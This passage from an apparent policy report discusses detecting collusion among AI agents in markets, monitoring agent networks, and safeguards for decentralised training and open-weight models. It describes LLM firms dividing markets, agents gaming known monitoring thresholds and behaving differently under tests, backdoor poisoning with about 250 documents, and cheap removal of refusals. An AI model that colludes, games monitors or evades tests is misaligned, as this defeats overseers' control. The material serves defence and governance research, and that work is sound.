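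Language models can do something similar without long training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their experiment on 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, in which models ran two firms that each made two products. When each firm could make a different product more cheaply, the firms divided the market in all ten runs. A firm might make 80 units of the product it could make more cheaply and only five of the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also point to risks in auctions, which Agrawal and colleagues studied in 2025, and to a form of collusion between platforms and sellers that Affonso described in 2026. For example, a platform could give the fastest replies to sellers that charge high prices, knowing that shopping agents usually accept the first offer.

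To detect a divided market, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If two firms each have half the market, concentration is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one sells 80 units and the other sells 5, it is about 0.89. Their program also checked whether firms specialised in one product, changed their output at the same time or kept it unusually similar for many rounds.

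The rules and penalties were public from the start of each run. A firm first received a warning. If the signs of collusion continued, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75% and finally 100%. A firm could also be barred from the market for several rounds, but it could reduce its fines by competing properly again. As described in the chapter on fees and fines, severe collusion fell from half of the runs to 5.6% of them.

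The threat of penalties wasn't enough by itself. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. It withheld another 244 suspensions because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. Using models from different companies didn't prevent collusion either, and a written ban made collusion worse when both firms used GPT-5 Mini.

One weakness is that concentration and specialisation determined both the fines and the final collusion scores, so a firm could have improved its score by learning what the program measured. Profits were 16% lower than in the runs without rules, but the fines may account for part of that. Comparing the prices customers paid would better test whether the firms had really begun to compete.

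### Monitoring a live market

Tests can't cover every combination of agents, so the operator also has to monitor them after release. One method is to draw an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and each message or payment is a line. The operator records what is normal, such as how many partners each type of agent has, and then looks for sudden changes. For example, if five of the 45 possible pairs among ten agents traded last week and 40 trade this week, the group may have started to work as a unit, and the operator should investigate.

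A graph also helps investigators decide where to look once they have found a problem. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But a graph of messages would have shown nothing suspicious in the collusion experiments, because the firms exchanged no messages. The operator also has to monitor prices and quantities.

To notice a build-up of resources, the operator has to total the resources across each owner's and each orchestrator's accounts, as it would to enforce a cap on concentration. The alarm also has to go off early enough for overseers to respond. If a group's share of resources doubles every week, an alarm at 5% gives overseers two weeks before the share reaches 20%, while an alarm at 15% gives them only about three days.

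Jumps in a group's ability are harder to see, and they matter most if a patchwork AGI is forming. The operator could give the group 50 new test tasks of similar difficulty every week. Suppose it normally solves ten. By chance alone, it would solve 13 or more in almost one week out of five, so a score of 13 is weak evidence of a jump. It would solve 20 or more only about once in 1,000 weeks, so a score of 20 would justify an investigation. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so the operator should mix these tasks with ordinary jobs.

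### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose agents make a million exchanges in a day and ten of them are collusive. A detector catches 99% of collusive exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. It will flag about ten collusive exchanges and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking the day's alarms will take about 168 hours.

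The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory test where half of the exchanges were collusive, because 99.9% of its alarms would be real. Severe collusion was about that common in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' runs without rules, so their results don't show how many honest firms the program would flag in a market where collusion is rare. However, they set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing some collusion early on.

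A second detector with the same accuracy would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one, but only if the two made their mistakes independently.

Looking for patterns over time can work better. Suppose 10,000 pairs of agents each make 100 of the million exchanges, and one pair makes all ten collusive ones. If the operator investigates only pairs with at least three alarms, it will almost certainly catch the colluding pair and will investigate only one or two honest pairs. This too depends on mistakes being independent. Two honest agents that always charge the same price because a regulator sets it could trigger the alarm every time. The method would also miss collusion spread across ten pairs.

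Because some alarms will be false, the first response to one should be easy to reverse. An operator can delay a payment while somebody checks it, and impose fines only if the pattern continues.

### Gaming thresholds and protecting privacy

Agents that know a threshold can stay just below it. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, one condition for relief from a fine was a market concentration of no more than 0.65, which two firms can meet even if one of them sells 77% of a product. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit such fixed thresholds.

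An operator could publish the rule against dividing markets but choose a secret threshold at random each day, for example between 0.55 and 0.65. Firms that kept concentration at 0.64 would then exceed the threshold on 90% of days. Some honest firms would also exceed it occasionally, so the operator should again wait for a pattern before imposing a penalty. As with other secret thresholds, independent auditors would have to check that the operator used this one fairly.

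Monitoring also exposes private information. A drug company's messages may reveal which protein it is studying, and even a list of its payments could be enough for a rival to work out that it has hired experts in liver damage. Harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. The operator could therefore limit its detectors to records of who dealt with whom, when and for how much, while owners keep the messages in encrypted logs. Investigators would open the messages only after repeated alarms and with the approval of somebody outside the company that runs the market. Reducing false alarms also protects privacy, because investigators read fewer innocent messages. Without the messages, detectors can't recognise a dangerous request by its wording, so high-risk services such as DNA synthesis would need closer inspection.

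Publishing all the data would avoid giving the operator special access, but it could make collusion easier. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices concrete suppliers actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each supplier could see when another offered a discount. An agent market should give its monitors detailed prices immediately, but show competitors only delayed or average prices.

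How much anyone can monitor depends on how the agents are organised. The operator of a swarm can record everything its own agents do on its machines. A market's operator sees what passes through its platform and can require owners to keep logs of related deals made elsewhere. On a permissionless network, anyone can study payments on the public ledger but not private messages, and nobody can force agents to take a test. A buyer can test its own agents together with other owners' agents that they are likely to hire, but it would have to repeat the test often because those owners can change their models at any time.

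## Safeguards for decentralised training and open weights

An owner may switch an agent to a model that dozens of strangers trained together. Any of those strangers could have sabotaged it, so safeguards have to begin during training.

### How separate computers train one model

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of text. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips in a data centre share their adjustments several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

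Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each computer train alone for many steps before it shares anything. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a later version of the method for a language model from the company Covenant AI:

1. Each contributor starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
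2. It works out how far each parameter has moved. These differences are its update.
3. It compresses the update. From each block of 4,096 numbers it sends only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next update.
4. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average, so all the copies are identical again.

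Sharing the updates took 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. The method becomes less efficient as more contributors join. Epoch AI estimates that going from one contributor to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing power by a third, and that 10,000 contributors might need six times as much computing power as a data centre to get the same result.

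Every contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, because each contributor held the whole model. Steffen Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that renting these chips costs about $50 an hour and says almost no one can join on those terms. His company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model by layers, so a contributor needs only one older chip, which rents for $1.25 an hour. Each contributor passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next layers. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, because contributors' computers can generate attempted solutions while a few central machines train the model on them. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using over 800 computers.

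Contributors also want to be paid. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays them in digital tokens in proportion to how useful their updates are. Its developers first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters and then Covenant-72B.

### The largest runs

Training runs are usually measured by the number of basic calculations, or FLOP, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of text. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Covenant-72B was the largest published run of its type as of May 2026. The parameter and token counts below are the developers' own figures. The FLOP figures for Consilience and the Pluralis models were calculated with this formula.

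| Model | Finished or reported | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, on the Templar network) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
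| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the last of these as a systems test. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 1,000 times the compute used in the largest decentralised runs.

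Companies sometimes claim records based on parameter count alone. 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model of that size over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, but a large model may have had very little training. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, yet its two-day test covered only 1.1 billion tokens and used about 700 times fewer FLOP than Covenant-72B's training. 0G Labs began retraining its model in public in March 2026 and promised to publish the weights and test results, which would settle whether its claim is justified.

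Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some tests of common sense. Matching a model from 2023 is an achievement for contributors linked by ordinary internet connections, but it is still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but it doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade because they would need too many chips.

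Large companies can use the same methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for training across distant data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites. One company could stop such a run entirely, so it would not be decentralised.

### Checking that contributors did the work

A contributor who gets paid for updates has a reason to send in random numbers or copy someone else's work. Repeating all the training would expose this but double the computation. Gauntlet uses a validator, a program that tests a sample of the updates by measuring how well the model predicts a small amount of text before and after applying each one. Updates that improve the predictions more get a better score. The validator also keeps a running ranking, so that one lucky or unlucky sample doesn't decide a contributor's pay.

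To catch copying, the validator checks whether a contributor's update improves the model more on the text assigned to that contributor than on randomly chosen text. If the update helps more on the random text, the contributor probably trained on something else or copied another update, and gets a negative score.

On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, and the system merged 16.9 of them. It accepted at most 20 updates a round, and some submissions were faulty or late, so an update could be left out without its contributor having cheated. Lidin and colleagues didn't plant any saboteurs, so the run doesn't show how well the checks would work against a determined one. Macrocosmos opened a run to everyone in June 2025, and Cruz writes that the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The company rented all the machines for Orion-100B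 itself, and it has yet to show that its method works at that scale on strangers' machines.

### Limiting a corrupted update

Some bad updates will get through, so the rule for merging updates has to limit the effect of any single one. Suppose five contributors propose changing a parameter by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and −5. Averaging these gives −0.91, so one contributor can move the parameter far in the wrong direction. The median is 0.11, close to the 0.115 it would be without the extreme value.

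Covenant-72B's rule still averages the updates, but first scales each one relative to the median size so that an outsized update can't dominate. The rule applies to whole updates, but the effect is similar to shrinking −5 to −0.12 in the example. The average is then 0.068, so the parameter moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

Both rules fail if enough contributors are dishonest. If three of the five propose −5, the median is also −5. The cost of hardware offers some protection, since supplying 11 of Covenant-72B's 20 updates honestly enough to pass the checks would take chips costing about $550 an hour. A median can also discard good work. If one contributor trains on medical papers and the others on novels, the medical update may be the most useful and also the least like the others.

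Subtle changes are harder to stop than extreme ones. A modern model has billions of parameters, and errors too small to stand out in any one of them can add up to a large error overall. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) classes merging rules that allow this as weak, and cites an attack that badly damaged a model's performance despite such a rule. (In computing, "Byzantine" describes participants that may behave in any way.) A stronger rule has to check the whole update for suspicious patterns, which takes more computation.

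### Screening the text and testing the model

A saboteur may plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model still predicts ordinary text as well as before, so a validator that tests it only on ordinary text won't detect the backdoor.

In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text it takes to corrupt a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The behaviour was harmless and the training was centralised, so the result may not apply exactly to harmful behaviour or decentralised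 training. But it suggests that a very small share of poisoned text can be enough, and that an organiser can't rely on honest contributors' data to dilute a dishonest contributor's.

Covenant AI prepared and hosted the training text itself, so it could screen everything once and know what each contributor should have used. An organiser that lets contributors bring their own private text gains variety but loses this check. In reinforcement learning, contributors supply text as part of their work. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes how dishonest participants could use this text to poison a model, and proposes defences. One general safeguard is to recalculate a sample of the answers and check that the current model could have written them, since the model would usually give text inserted by hand a low probability. According to the paper, in November 2025 such systems existed only as tests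 and none yet paid its contributors, so nobody knew how well they would work once contributors had a financial reason to cheat.

The organiser should also test intermediate versions of the model for dangerous abilities and for damage. A training round of Covenant-72B took about 21 minutes, so a daily test would have covered roughly 68 rounds. If the organiser saves and tests a version every day, and finds a problem on the day it arises, it can go back to the last good version and lose no more than a day's work. A model that passes may still have a backdoor, because random tests are unlikely to hit a secret trigger. The tests should be private, because contributors who know the questions can train the model to pass.

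### Who may stop a run

If a test finds a serious problem, someone has to be able to stop the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns of a "no off-switch problem" in peer-to-peer training, where a regulator has no single point of control to target. However, runs so far have had several points of control. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to select the updates, on Cloudflare to store them and on the Bittensor blockchain to pay for them.

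A dispute over Bittensor shows why contributors should agree on these powers in advance. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Samuel Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling the three-person group that manages upgrades, and of suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replies that he has no power to suspend payments. Whoever is right, two of the network's most prominent members disagreed about who could stop payments, and few contributors would keep running machines that cost $50 an hour if they weren't paid.

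The organiser should therefore publish the stopping rule before the run starts, specifying which test results trigger a pause, who decides and how many of them have to agree. Even then, a pause stops only the joint work. In a run like Covenant-72B, every contributor has a complete copy of the model and can continue alone. If the organiser instead splits the model by layers, each contributor holds only one part, which is useless unless the others pool theirs. Splitting is therefore safer for a model that might turn out to be dangerous, but it requires more of the participants to be reliable.

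### What still works once weights are public

Covenant AI published intermediate versions of its model as well as the final one. After publication, a developer can't ban a user, monitor requests or withdraw a flawed version. Users can also train away a model's refusals at little cost. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to remove nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model.

Removing dangerous text before training works better, because a user would have to teach the model something it never learned instead of just changing its behaviour. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. After further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, they recovered much less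 of the knowledge than models with other safeguards did. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so filtering might not stop an agent with a search engine. Filtering is also less suitable for cybersecurity, because attackers and programmers need mostly the same knowledge.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test the most dangerous version that others are likely to make of it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, found that it was still weaker than a model OpenAI already offered as a service, and released the models. A developer can also release a model in stages, first as a service, then to selected researchers and finally to everyone. The earlier stages let it find problems while it can still withdraw access.

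The delay also gives likely targets time to prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the maintainers of widely used programs could use it for a few months before criminals can. Like checking DNA orders, repairing those flaws helps defend against attackers whichever model they use, so it is worth doing whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

### Rules designed for data centres

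Most rules for powerful models apply above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Covenant-72B's training used about 1/20 of the EU threshold and 1/200 of California's.

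These thresholds count all the training in a run, wherever it takes place, so dividing the run among many computers doesn't exempt it, but does make it harder to notice. A frontier data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city, while 20 groups of eight chips are inconspicuous. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed several legal thresholds using only clusters too small for proposed registration rules, though at a much higher cost than in one data centre. Nobody has yet done this at close to frontier scale.

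Rahman considers chip tracking one of the best remedies. Sellers and owners would report who has each advanced chip to a register, and the chips might also confirm their location. Decentralised training is inefficient and so needs more chips, which makes a gap in the register easier to notice. One proposal would register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each contributor to Covenant-72B would have slightly exceeded that limit, but people who lend Pluralis a gaming computer would be far below it. Registering gaming computers too would intrude on millions of households for little benefit.

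Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling computers in general. This is a good argument against trying to control every chip, but it is less convincing against controls on the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also concludes that export controls remain relevant even if training becomes distributed. However, a compute threshold will miss more systems over time as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute.

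### Who is responsible for a jointly trained model

The AI Act places most duties on a model's provider. It defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the group itself.

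The provider of Covenant-72B appears to be Covenant AI, which designed the model, chose the text and published the result under its own name. The contributors resemble a cloud company that rents out machines, and treating them all as providers would require people who never saw most of the run to write technical documents. The guidelines generally treat text-generating models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as general-purpose, so Covenant AI would have some duties in the EU, including a copyright policy and a summary of the training text. Models under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

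A training run without a coordinator would be harder to regulate. Suppose that anonymous programmers wrote the software, contributors voted on the training text and the final weights appeared on a file-sharing network. A regulator might find a company that offers the model to customers, but perhaps nobody with the records needed to explain how it was trained. Large runs should therefore have a named, legally responsible organisation before they start. Contributors could insist on this, since without one they would be the easiest people to find if something went wrong.

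The guidelines can also leave a gap in responsibility after a model is released. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training away its refusals would take a tiny fraction of this, so the person who made the model more dangerous would probably not count as its provider, though other laws might still apply to what they did with it.

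### Open access or restriction

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* argues that centralised development lets a few corporations decide what "alignment" means and leaves computers elsewhere idle. Nous Research has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. With open weights, researchers can look for backdoors without permission, a hospital can keep its records on its own machines, and no company can cut off a customer it dislikes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that joint training could use data that its owners won't hand over.

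The case for restricting open weights is that publication is irreversible. A company that withholds a harmless model by mistake can still publish it later, but it cannot recall a dangerous one once others have downloaded it. Only one user among millions has to misuse the model to cause harm, and the people harmed would have had no say in the decision to publish.

Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on what the release adds to what people can already download. Covenant-72B adds very little risk, since Meta had already published a model trained with about 80 times as much computing power. Restricting it would have deprived researchers of a useful example for almost no gain in safety. The benefits of openness wouldn't justify publishing a model that, after hostile retraining, gave substantially more help with a biological weapon than any earlier open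 model. The organiser could offer such a model as a monitored service instead, but would have to decide this before training began, because if every contributor holds a full copy, the model is already out of the organiser's control.
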